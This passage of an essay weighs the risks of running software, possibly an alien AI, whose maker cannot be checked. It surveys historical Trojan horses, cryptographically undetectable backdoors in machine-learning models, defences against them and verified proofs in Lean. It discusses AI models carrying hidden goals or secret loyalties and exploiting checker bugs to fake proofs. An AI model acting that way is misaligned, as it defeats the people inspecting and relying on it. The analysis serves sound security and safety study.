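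Garrett still thinks openness should be the default, and that secrecy carries greater risks than disclosure. But he points out that nobody can recall content once it has been widely copied, and that researchers may have to decide whether to release it before they understand it. Openness is also "a norm that binds only those who choose to observe it", and neither states nor companies are parties to the declaration. He asks whether researchers should separate the decision to confirm a signal from the decision about what to do with its content, but he proposes no new rules.

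That separation might be hard to achieve. A signal could look like a simple beacon for years before better observations revealed a message in it, and by then many observatories would have recorded it or would know how to. News of a signal might also leak before anyone confirmed it. The press reported on blc1, a candidate signal that turned out to be radio interference, while researchers were still analysing it.

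Secrecy protects against careless or malicious outsiders by limiting how many people can run the program. But it doesn't protect against insiders, who would face the baits without independent critics, and it makes rivals more suspicious. Openness protects against a monopoly and against a mistaken decoding that nobody else can check. Garrett expects the decoding problem to get worse as people use AI to interpret signals, because a system trained on human material may produce a fluent reading that isn't faithful to the message. Openness also lets a good warning reach everyone, which is how caution becomes correlated, but it doesn't protect against a group that understands the warning and runs the program anyway.

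Whether secrecy or openness is safer depends on how long a secret would last and how persuasive the warnings would be. Suppose secrecy limits the program to five groups, each with an independent 2% chance of running it, but there is a 50% chance that it leaks to a hundred groups. The chance that somebody runs it is then about 48%. If all hundred groups had the program from the start, openness would be safer only if public discussion cut each group's chance to less than about a third of 2%. That seems achievable for universities and most governments, but much less so for people attracted by an offer of power over everyone else.

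Somebody would therefore quite likely run the program if the signal were strong and repeating and the program ran on ordinary computers. Joint refusal would have a much better chance if the signal were faint or brief, or if the program needed a data centre, because the possible users would then be few enough to negotiate with and monitor one another.

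## Trojan horses in ordinary software and equipment

People have often accepted software and equipment from makers they could not check, although nobody has ever had to decide whether to run an alien program. In the four cases below, the software or equipment had a hidden function.

| Case | Sender | Bait | Payload | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | A programmer at Bell Labs | A newer version of a basic programming tool | A secret password for every account | Several months, around 1975 | Its users noticed something odd about the tool |
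| Crypto AG | The CIA and West German intelligence | Cipher machines that seemed secure | Ciphers the senders could break | About 50 years, to 2018 | Journalists obtained the spies' own histories |
| Anom | The FBI and its partners | Phones for secret messages | A copy of every message for the police | Nearly three years, to 2021 | The police announced it |
| XZ Utils | A volunteer using the name Jia Tan | Free work on a common program | Control of servers for the holder of a secret key | Five weeks in 2024, after two years of preparation | An engineer looked into slow logins |

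### A backdoor that is not in the source code

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A program called a *compiler* translates it into *machine code*, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. People who want to check a program usually read its source code, but this only helps if the compiler translates it faithfully.

Paul Karger and Roger Schell saw the problem in 1974, when they evaluated the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their report with a commentary. The report describes an attacker who alters the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it translates the core of the operating system. Recompiling the system from clean source code would put the backdoor back. Replacing the compiler might not help either. The Multics compiler was written in the language it translated, so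 the old compiler had to translate each new version and could add the alteration to that too.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read the report and built such a compiler. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), explains it in three stages.

The first is a program that prints its own source code. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as a quotation. An English equivalent would be:

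Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction will write it out again in full. A program of this kind can also contain any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with the rest.

The second stage shows that a compiler can pass on information that is no longer in its source code. Programmers write \v for a character called the vertical tab, whose number is 11. To add this symbol to a compiler, a programmer first writes in the compiler's source code that \v means 11, and compiles it. The new compiler can handle \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source code with \v. The source code then defines \v only as \v, but every later compiler still gets the right number from the compiler used to build it.

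In the third stage, Thompson passed on a Trojan horse in the same way. He altered the compiler so that it checked for two particular programs:

1. If it was compiling the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a secret password for any account.
2. If it was compiling a new compiler, it added the code for both of these checks.

He compiled this version once, installed it and restored the original source code. Anyone could then read every line of the compiler and the login program without finding anything wrong, but rebuilding both programs from that code would reproduce the backdoor.

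Thompson kept the code for almost fifty years before anyone asked to see it. In research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), the programmer Russ Cox runs it on a simulated Unix machine of the period. The code is only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. When Cox used the altered compiler to build a new one from clean source code, the result was 12,918 bytes instead of 10,724. Anyone who had a clean copy to compare it with would easily have noticed the extra 20%.

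The Trojan horse did spread, but only to another group at Bell Labs, which copied the altered compiler from Thompson's machine. The people involved disagree about what happened next. *Need trojan horse info* (Plotnick, 1983) reposts messages from 1982 in which Thompson's colleague Dennis Ritchie says it lasted several months, until somebody happened to copy a clean program from another system. John Mashey, who used one of the affected machines, recalls that the compiler contained a named function that did not appear in its source code. In *Thompson trojan put into practice* (2021), Thompson blames a bug that made the compiler a byte longer each time it compiled itself. He says the group played with it until they broke the copying mechanism, and he is not sure they ever understood what they had found.

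If Mashey or Thompson is right, careless work gave the Trojan horse away, and a more careful sender would have avoided it.

### Checking one compiler with another

Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely write themselves, however closely they study the source. This problem had no good answer for about twenty years. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes one, which Wheeler developed from a suggestion by the programmer Henry Spencer. It requires a second compiler from elsewhere.

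Call the suspect compiler A and the second compiler T. The simplest version of the test has three steps:

1. Use T to compile A's source code. Call the result B.
2. Use A and B to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the two results of step 2, bit by bit.

Comparing A with B directly would not show whether A contains a Trojan horse, because different compilers turn the same source code into different machine code. But if A has no Trojan horse, A and B both behave as the same source code specifies, so they should produce identical outputs from the same input in step 2. If A adds a Trojan horse to every compiler it builds, only A's output will contain it, so the outputs will differ.

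T doesn't have to be fast, or even free of Trojan horses, as long as nothing hidden in it affects this test. To escape detection, an attacker would have to put a matching Trojan horse in both A and T. That is hard, because the defenders can choose T after the attack or write it themselves. Wheeler has used the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a very large and widely used compiler. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, have used it too. They got identical results on three versions of Linux, but Wheeler notes that these systems had a lot in common, including their use of GCC.

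The test works only if the defenders have the source code, A always produces the same output from the same input, and the hardware has not been sabotaged. Hardware is much harder to compare than software. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 researchers demonstrated a form of processor sabotage that a single employee at a chip factory could carry out.

A more basic limitation is that passing the test shows only that the machine code matches the source code. Somebody still has to read the source code and judge whether it is harmless. Wheeler has turned an almost impossible job into an ordinary one, but people often neglect it. According to Cox, hardly anyone checks that the programs they download match the source code, even when it is published.

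### Cipher machines from a company that spies owned

Governments bought from the Swiss firm Crypto AG to protect themselves from foreign spies. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the firm for about $5.75 million. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF later obtained both agencies' internal histories of the operation. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the Post's account.

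The payload was a weakness in the mathematics. An electronic cipher machine can generate a long stream of apparently random characters, the key, and add it to the message. If the stream repeats, two pieces of text, *m*₁ and *m*₂, will get the same stretch of key, *k*. An eavesdropper who subtracts one coded piece from the other gets

(*m*₁ + *k*) − (*m*₂ + *k*) = *m*₁ − *m*₂.

An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) realised that a circuit could seem to produce an endless random key while repeating often enough for the agency to break it. If two messages are enciphered with the same stretch of key, subtracting one from the other cancels the key. This leaves the difference between two pieces of ordinary language, which codebreakers can often separate by guessing likely words. In 1967 Crypto launched its first cipher machine whose workings the NSA had designed.

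The ciphers in these machines were weak all the time, so there was no trigger. The spies still had to intercept the messages, because the machines sent them nothing. The agencies required that a rigged cipher pass the usual statistical tests and that its fault, if anyone found it, be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". Crypto sold secure versions to friendly governments and rigged ones to most others. It had customers in more than 120 countries, and at times in the 1980s its machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

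Most of the staff knew nothing about this, which made them more convincing when they sold the machines but meant that engineers might find the weaknesses or fix them. Peter Frutiger, an engineer who suspected the firm of working with German intelligence, apparently fixed the machines of its Syrian customers without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages, and Crypto's chief executive fired him. Two other engineers found that they could break one device by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original.

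Customers became suspicious too. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina believed its Crypto machines had helped the British. Crypto sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician secretly working with the CIA. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler but that their main Crypto product was unbreakable, and they kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, who did not know his products were rigged. The publicity after his release led at least six countries to cancel or suspend their contracts, but Iran went back to buying almost immediately.

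So suspicion alone did little to protect customers who needed cipher machines and had no proof. The Soviet Union and China avoided the problem by never buying from Crypto. Switzerland did buy from Crypto but seems to have received only secure machines. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation of a parliamentary committee's findings, attributes this partly to the machines being made in Switzerland, where officials could inspect them and even influence their design. But having a local supplier was not enough, since a second Swiss firm sold insecure equipment to the Swiss government.

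A sender who plants a weakness cannot be sure of being the only one to use it, and this one also helped countries that had not planted it. Swiss intelligence learned about the rigged machines in 1993 and set about using them to read foreign messages. Five European countries had belonged since 1976 to an alliance that exchanged details of Crypto's weakened ciphers.

The FBI used a similar plan against criminals. In 2018 the authorities shut down Phantom Secure, a firm that sold encrypted phones to gangs. A developer who was working on a replacement, Anom, then offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. Anom was a phone with a messaging app hidden behind a calculator. The app encrypted messages, but it also sent a copy of each one to a server where the police could read it. The US authorities said that more than 12,000 of the phones reached over 300 criminal groups. In June 2021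 the police announced the operation, which they called Trojan Shield, and reported more than 800 arrests.

Anom phones spread through distributors whom criminals already trusted. Many of these distributors used the phones for their own crimes and recommended them sincerely. Their experience was evidence that the phones worked, but it couldn't show who else was reading the messages. A popular AI model could gain a good reputation in much the same way.

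### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a free file-compression tool included in most Linux systems. For years it depended largely on one unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful improvements. Other accounts, which now look like part of the same scheme, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control of the project, which he eventually did.

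In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. Its code was hidden in what looked like test files. The script that unpacked it was in the release package but not in the public repository where developers normally read the source code. On some Linux systems, the backdoor interfered with SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely, to let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

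Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of database software. He noticed that SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux and had not yet reached the more conservative versions that run most servers.

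Openness had not made anyone suspicious, but once Freund became suspicious, it let him take the release apart and show other people what was wrong with it. Jia Tan's good record was genuine, because the earlier improvements were useful. That record served as bait by persuading Collin to hand over the access that the attack required.

### How well the comparison fits AI

In all four cases the recipients relied on a maker whose work they could not fully check, as nearly everyone who uses an AI model does. One supplier can also reach many people who have never heard of it. Wheeler gives the example of XcodeGhost in 2015, when attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools. The copy added malicious code to the apps they built, and one security firm estimated that it affected more than 4,000 of them. An AI model that thousands of companies build into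 their products could spread a payload just as widely, and their customers might not know which model they were using.

Thompson's compiler is a particularly close parallel when developers use one AI model to help build the next. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe could pass from one model to the next, even if nobody deliberately added them to the new one. This would be less dependable than Thompson's method, because the compiler copied its alteration exactly, whereas a model would have to influence its successor's training through the data it produced or the code it wrote. The result might only roughly match what the sender wanted.

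The comparison is weaker for what the payload can do. Thompson's code looked for two programs and made the same changes every time, so anyone who understood it could predict exactly when it would act. An AI with a hidden goal could choose when to act and try a different method if the first failed. Crypto had to send a mathematician to Buenos Aires to calm a worried customer, but an AI could reassure its users itself, and they might well be asking it for security advice. However, a sender can test 99 lines of code and know what they will do, while a hidden goal might lead an AI to act too early.

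A model is also harder to inspect than ordinary software. Freund could follow the XZ script line by line, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Wheeler's test doesn't solve this problem. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and the program that trained it. In principle, a developer could fix every random choice, repeat the training and check that the weights came out the same. This would cost about as much as the original training, and a match would prove only that the weights came from that data and that program. After a match, a programmer can still read and understand a compiler's source code, but a model's training data contains far more text than anyone could read, and even someone who read it all could not work out from it how the model would behave. The recipients of the alien library would be even worse off, because they would have no training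 data and no second supplier.

An AI model with a planted payload would also lack some of the clues that exposed ordinary Trojan horses. Thompson's compiler was longer than it should have been, and the XZ backdoor slowed down logins by adding computation. A model with a payload can have the same number of weights as a clean one, and it does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, whether or not the payload is active.

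Crypto AG's trouble with its engineers is more encouraging. Making a convincing product required capable engineers, and they kept finding the planted fault. An AI company that wanted to plant a payload would have the same problem while people did the technical work, but the problem would be smaller if AI systems did most of it.

### The Trojan horses nobody has found

These cases are a biased sample, because people can study only the Trojan horses they know about. Suppose they know of four. If they discover nine out of ten, there were probably four or five altogether, but if they discover one in a hundred, there may have been about 400. They can't tell from the known cases which is closer to the truth.

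There are signs of more cases than the famous ones. Former Western intelligence officials told the Post that the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third, but the documents contain no details of either. The Swiss committee received a fact sheet in 2007 stating that many manufacturers built weaknesses into devices for some of their customers, and that the United States and some of its allies were responsible for the practice.

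The bias also makes discovery look like a matter of luck, bugs and confessions, because the known cases were found that way. A company that catches a backdoor in a routine review may remove it and never tell anyone. Other cases may have stayed secret because the sender made no mistakes.

Cox observes that people run unchecked software all the time and that far less goes wrong than one might expect. This is good evidence that destructive Trojan horses are fairly rare, since their victims would notice. It is much weaker evidence about those that only enable spying, as Crypto's machines did for decades, or those whose trigger has not yet occurred.

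A better way to measure detection is to plant something harmless and see who finds it, as Karger and Schell did while working on Multics. One of their backdoors responded only to a password of 72 binary digits, so nobody would set it off by accident. It took them about 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. They told the manufacturer, Honeywell, which removed it before it could reach other customers. They also made a harmless change that would become a working backdoor if one instruction were altered, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell hinted at this change in their published report, yet nobody found it until about a year later, when an intensive security audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message. This is only one trial, but it avoids the same bias, because Karger and Schell would have known about the change even if nobody else had found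 it.

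## Can inspection show that a gift is safe?

A more careful search might have uncovered Karger and Schell's hidden change sooner. But the fourth premise of the alien library argument is that no inspection, however skilled, can rule out a payload. Several theorems in computer science seem to support this premise, but they are narrower than people often assume. Recipients can also avoid some of the difficulty by inspecting what a gift produces instead of the gift itself.

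### Why there is no perfect detector

Henry Gordon Rice proved the most general of these theorems in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University. According to *Rice's theorem*, whenever some programs have a behavior, such as eventually deleting a file, and others lack it, no single method can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has that behavior.

The proof relies on Turing's 1936 result that no method can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect detector for programs that delete files. To find out whether some program P ever stops, they could write a new program that runs P inside a simulated computer, where it can't touch any real files, and then deletes a real file. The new program would delete the file if and only if P stops, so running the detector on it would reveal whether P stops. This would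 work for any P, but Turing had shown that no method can.

In 1984 Fred Cohen, who pioneered the study of computer viruses, gave a short argument about viruses in particular. *Cure of Computer Viruses* sets it out as a few lines of program. Suppose that a procedure D can examine any program and is always right about whether it is a virus. Cohen's program, CV, applies D to CV itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts:

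- If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing.
- If D classifies CV as harmless, CV infects other programs and does damage once its trigger occurs.

D is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can always be right. The argument also covers Trojan horses, because any other payload could replace the infection. Cohen (1987) concluded in *Computer Viruses* that defending against viruses was infeasible in large classes of systems.

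But CV defeats only D, the detector it contains. Someone who knew D's verdict could classify CV correctly by reversing it. The argument shows that every detector misclassifies some program, without showing that any one program defeats them all. It also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Writing CV requires a copy of D, which a sender many light years away would not have, although an AI running on Earth might learn how its inspectors worked.

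Detectors can also avoid mistakes by sometimes giving no verdict. A cautious detector can be right about every program it clears if it can leave some harmless programs uncleared. Recipients who run only cleared programs will then lose some useful software but stay safe. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, recommends this kind of approach, writing that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that people should redefine the problem. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, redefined it by replacing virus detection with a form of risk assessment that a computer can decide for many kinds of program behaviour.

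Programmers can make programs easier to check by writing them in a restricted language. If the language has no instruction for opening a file, programs written in it can't delete one. If it only allows loops with a fixed number of repetitions, its programs always stop. Recipients could refuse to run anything that wasn't written in such a language, though they might then have to refuse the whole library.

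A harder problem for AI is that people can prove a system has a property only if they can define that property. An engineer can state precisely that a program must never write outside its own memory, but nobody knows how to state as precisely that an adviser must never talk its users into something they will regret.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

An inspector could in principle test a language model on every input, because the model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces and accepts inputs only up to a maximum length. The number of possible inputs is therefore a bigger obstacle to inspection than Rice's theorem, at least for one answer of limited length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 pieces, and a payload might respond to only one of them. Software that tries to prove facts about a whole network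 without testing each input stalls on networks with billions of weights, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025).

So the difficulty is how much work inspection takes, and cryptographers are experts in making things hard to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that will make the model approve it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

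If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the company can add such a backdoor to any model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original give different answers. Seeing some working triggers would not help the bank make another. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that secure websites already depend on.

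If the bank has the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only certain simple models. One kind uses *random Fourier features*, passing its data through randomly chosen waves before learning from them. Another is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. For both, no efficient method can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than guessing.

These proofs need stronger assumptions. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that no efficient method can solve certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Designers of encryption meant to resist quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem. The proof for the one-layer network assumes that nobody can efficiently find a *planted clique*, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

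In the versions where the bank sees everything, the company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in its choice of random numbers. Repeating the training with the same random numbers is the nearest equivalent of Wheeler's compiler test, but it would not reveal the backdoor because both copies would contain it. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or obtain proof that the company had drawn them fairly.

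*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in the backdoor for random Fourier features. People without the key can manipulate the model even more effectively than the company can with it, so the key is of little use to the company even though it stays secret.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some networks with many layers. The key to their backdoor lets its holder change an input greatly while barely changing the output, so a security system might treat two very different images as nearly the same. Even inspectors with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guess whether a trainer had planted this backdoor, because honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs. So finding a pair would not prove dishonesty. A dishonest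 trainer has the advantage of already knowing a pair, when nobody else can find one in a reasonable time.

The result requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses the data, and later layers that do not greatly magnify or shrink differences. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 extension that covers some language models. It depends on a way of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient for practical use, and even honestly built models would have to contain scrambled programs. None of these theorems applies to language models trained in the usual way. They do show that a sender could build some models whose safety nobody can confirm by inspection, which is a good reason not to treat a clean inspection as proof of safety.

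Attackers who can only add examples to a model's training data are more limited, because the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can learn the same rule if they have full access to the model and as many examples as the attacker used, each correctly labelled as a trigger or not. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, so the backdoor doesn't work.

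Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When Kaneko made the rule too hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This helps most when the sender is honest and fears tampering by outsiders. A dishonest sender can alter the weights directly, and Kaneko's proof doesn't cover that. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, and may not have any until the payload has acted.

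### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands without first checking them for germs.

Their simplest example is a faulty arithmetic program. Suppose it works with the numbers from 0 to 99, dropping any hundreds so that 60 + 70 gives 30, and is wrong for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To work out 27 + 58, a user chooses a random number, such as 64. The user has the program add 64 to 27, which gives 91, and subtract 64 from 58, which gives 94 (−6 plus 100). The program then adds 91 and 94, which gives 85, the right answer.

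All three steps will be correct about 61% of the time. After a hundred repetitions with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certain to be right. Rigging the program to get 27 + 58 wrong would hardly matter, because the program would almost never receive that sum.

The method works because people can rebuild one sum from others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for AI models when the correct answers lie close to a simple pattern, such as a linear or polynomial function or a short series of yes-or-no questions. The defender doesn't have to assume anything about the model, or even see its weights. These results guarantee that tampering will make almost no difference to the cleaned-up answers, though those answers may still sometimes be wrong.

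They call this evidence "preliminary", and it would be hard to extend to the alien library, because nobody knows a simple formula that comes close to the right answers about medicine, and people who had one would have less need of the library.

The 2022 paper describes drawbacks of other ways to clean a model. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger that depends on a small change, but the defender has to know roughly how large the change might be. A sender who expected the noise could prepare a trigger that survived it. A backdoor based on digital signatures can also survive a little more training.

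### Waiting for the trigger

A defender might not need to find the trigger in advance, because somebody has to send it to the model before the payload can act. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function that gives a yes-or-no answer to every input.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
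3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer to the trigger. The alteration may change no more than a small share of all answers, *ε*.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of losing is roughly proportional to *dε*. Here *d* measures how complicated the permitted functions are, as the largest number of inputs for which they can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender wins by repeatedly learning a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, then having the learned functions vote on the correct answer to the suspicious input. The samples will usually miss a rare exception, so the vote will usually go against it.

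A defender with realistic computing power can still win if an efficient method can learn the permitted functions from examples. But if the attacker can use any reasonably small program, the defender can do little better than guess, assuming certain methods of scrambling programs are secure.

Defence can also be much easier than learning. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If each test splits the inputs in half, only about one input in a million will follow any particular path of 20 tests. Suppose the tree has 1,000 end points and the attacker may change its answer on at most one input in a trillion. To single out the trigger, the altered tree will almost always have to apply at least 20 tests to it. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input reaches 20 tests. This would cause a false alarm less than 0.1% of the time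 and miss the trigger just as rarely.

The defender has a chance in this game only because the attacker can't choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues added that rule because choosing the trigger would make the backdoor too easy to hide. A real sender can choose it, and may never have made an honest version of the model. The results are therefore more encouraging for people who expect tampering with an honest model than for people who distrust its maker.

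No known inspection could show that a large AI model from a hostile sender is safe. The fourth premise is therefore a reasonable assumption about the library, although nobody has proved it for every AI. But even if the recipients can't show that the AI is safe, they may be able to check the particular things it gives them.

### Accepting a proof from a stranger

If a stranger claims that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, anyone can check the claim with one multiplication, without knowing the stranger's motives or how the stranger found the two numbers.

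Hippke and Learned used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what a message from space might contain. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, an AI made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. No person could have read it all, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

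They could do this because a formal proof breaks an argument into small steps. Each step must follow from the axioms or from earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. A fairly small program called the *kernel* checks every step. If the kernel works properly and every step passes, the conclusion follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or why. The large programs that help people write Lean don't have to be trustworthy, and neither does an AI that uses them.

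Checking is also much faster than discovery. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes on a large computer, and that another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it, and mathematicians knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before they could explain why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers. Its draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove. A much shorter Lean proof, of 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November.

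Even a proof can be dangerous to open, because a Lean file can contain code that runs while the computer processes it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the blog to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician first put it in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the machine. For the Riemann proof, the final checks used an "inert export", which listed the steps but contained no code to run. Recipients of an alien proof could insist on a similar format so that they could read it without running it.

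### What people still have to trust

The kernel cannot check whether the statement being proved is the one people had in mind. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. It is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The Riemann hypothesis was comparatively easy to check for this kind of mistake because experts had already examined its definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

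Other theorems need far more definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. That reasoning works if the prover is honest, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false. But a hostile prover could choose definitions that made the theorem true but empty, so recipients who distrust the source should write the statement and its definitions themselves.

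The checker can have faults too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with help from AI. The conjecture states that if you start with a number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug, and a slightly outdated version of nanoda accepted it because of a different bug.

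In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson compares a second checker to a spare car that people tow everywhere and that also fails when they need it. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. But two days later, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. A second checker is therefore useful, but it can't guarantee that a proof is correct.

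Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean apparently approving a nonsensical proof because of a fault in how it handled text. The version of Lean used for the Riemann proof still had that fault, so it was more important that nanoda, which is written in another programming language, also accepted the proof.

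Con-leche is an attempt to deal with bugs more thoroughly. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that the software that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs. Thompson hid his Trojan horse in that kind of software. The developers therefore made a second version, con-ron, in another language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

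A suspicious reader might object that Claude wrote con-leche, under close human supervision, and also helped find the Riemann proof. This is a good reason to also use nanoda, which the programmer Chris Bailey wrote separately. The logic itself is a smaller worry. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that mathematicians can translate results from Lean's logic into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets, so a contradiction in Lean's logic would also be a contradiction in the extended set theory.

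Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, discusses the fear that an AI might exploit a bug in the checker to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, had not seen an AI try this unless asked to. An AI working for a hostile sender might well try. A proof sent from space before Lean existed could not target Lean's bugs, for the same reason that Leech's blind attacker could not target our computers. But an alien AI that was running on Earth and could study Lean would be much better able to target them. It would therefore be safer to take a proof from a fixed message than from a conversation with the library.

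### Why a cure is harder to check

Drugs have no equivalent of the kernel. Proving a drug safe would require a precise definition of harm and a description of the human body complete enough to work out everything the drug would do. People have neither, so they test drugs on volunteers.

Suppose that 3,000 people take an alien drug and none is harmed. Statisticians could be 95% confident that it harms fewer than about one in 1,000 similar people under the same conditions and over the same period. Unlike a proof about all whole numbers, which covers even those nobody has written down, the trial covers only the conditions that the doctors tested. A five-year trial would not reveal that the drug caused infertility after twenty years.

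Drugs designed by people can have delayed effects too, but their makers usually don't want to hide them. A hostile sender could design a drug specifically to pass the trials. Inspection would still help if the drug were a small molecule, because chemists could identify every atom and compare the molecule with substances they understood. A molecule of a few dozen atoms has little room for a complicated trigger, although it could do slow damage.

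The microscopic machines in Hippke and Learned's example would be much harder to check than a drug. They could contain computers, so inspectors would also face all the problems of checking an unknown program. Engineers might prove the design safe in a mathematical model of the machine, but the proof would help only if the model matched reality. A sender who understood physics better than people do could exploit something the model left out.

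Some gifts, such as software, fall between a proof and a machine. If people can state exactly what a program must do, the sender can supply a proof that it does so, and a kernel can check that proof. This would work well for a program that sorts a list, but not for one that gives medical advice. Even a correct result could be harmful. A proof that a fast method for breaking the world's ciphers works would not make the method safe to publish.

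The recipients could also treat the library as a source of suggestions. For example, they could ask how a disease works, test each part of the explanation in their own laboratories and design a drug themselves. This would be slower than following a blueprint, and the AI would still influence which ideas they tried. But it would leave fewer places to hide a payload, because people would understand what they were building.

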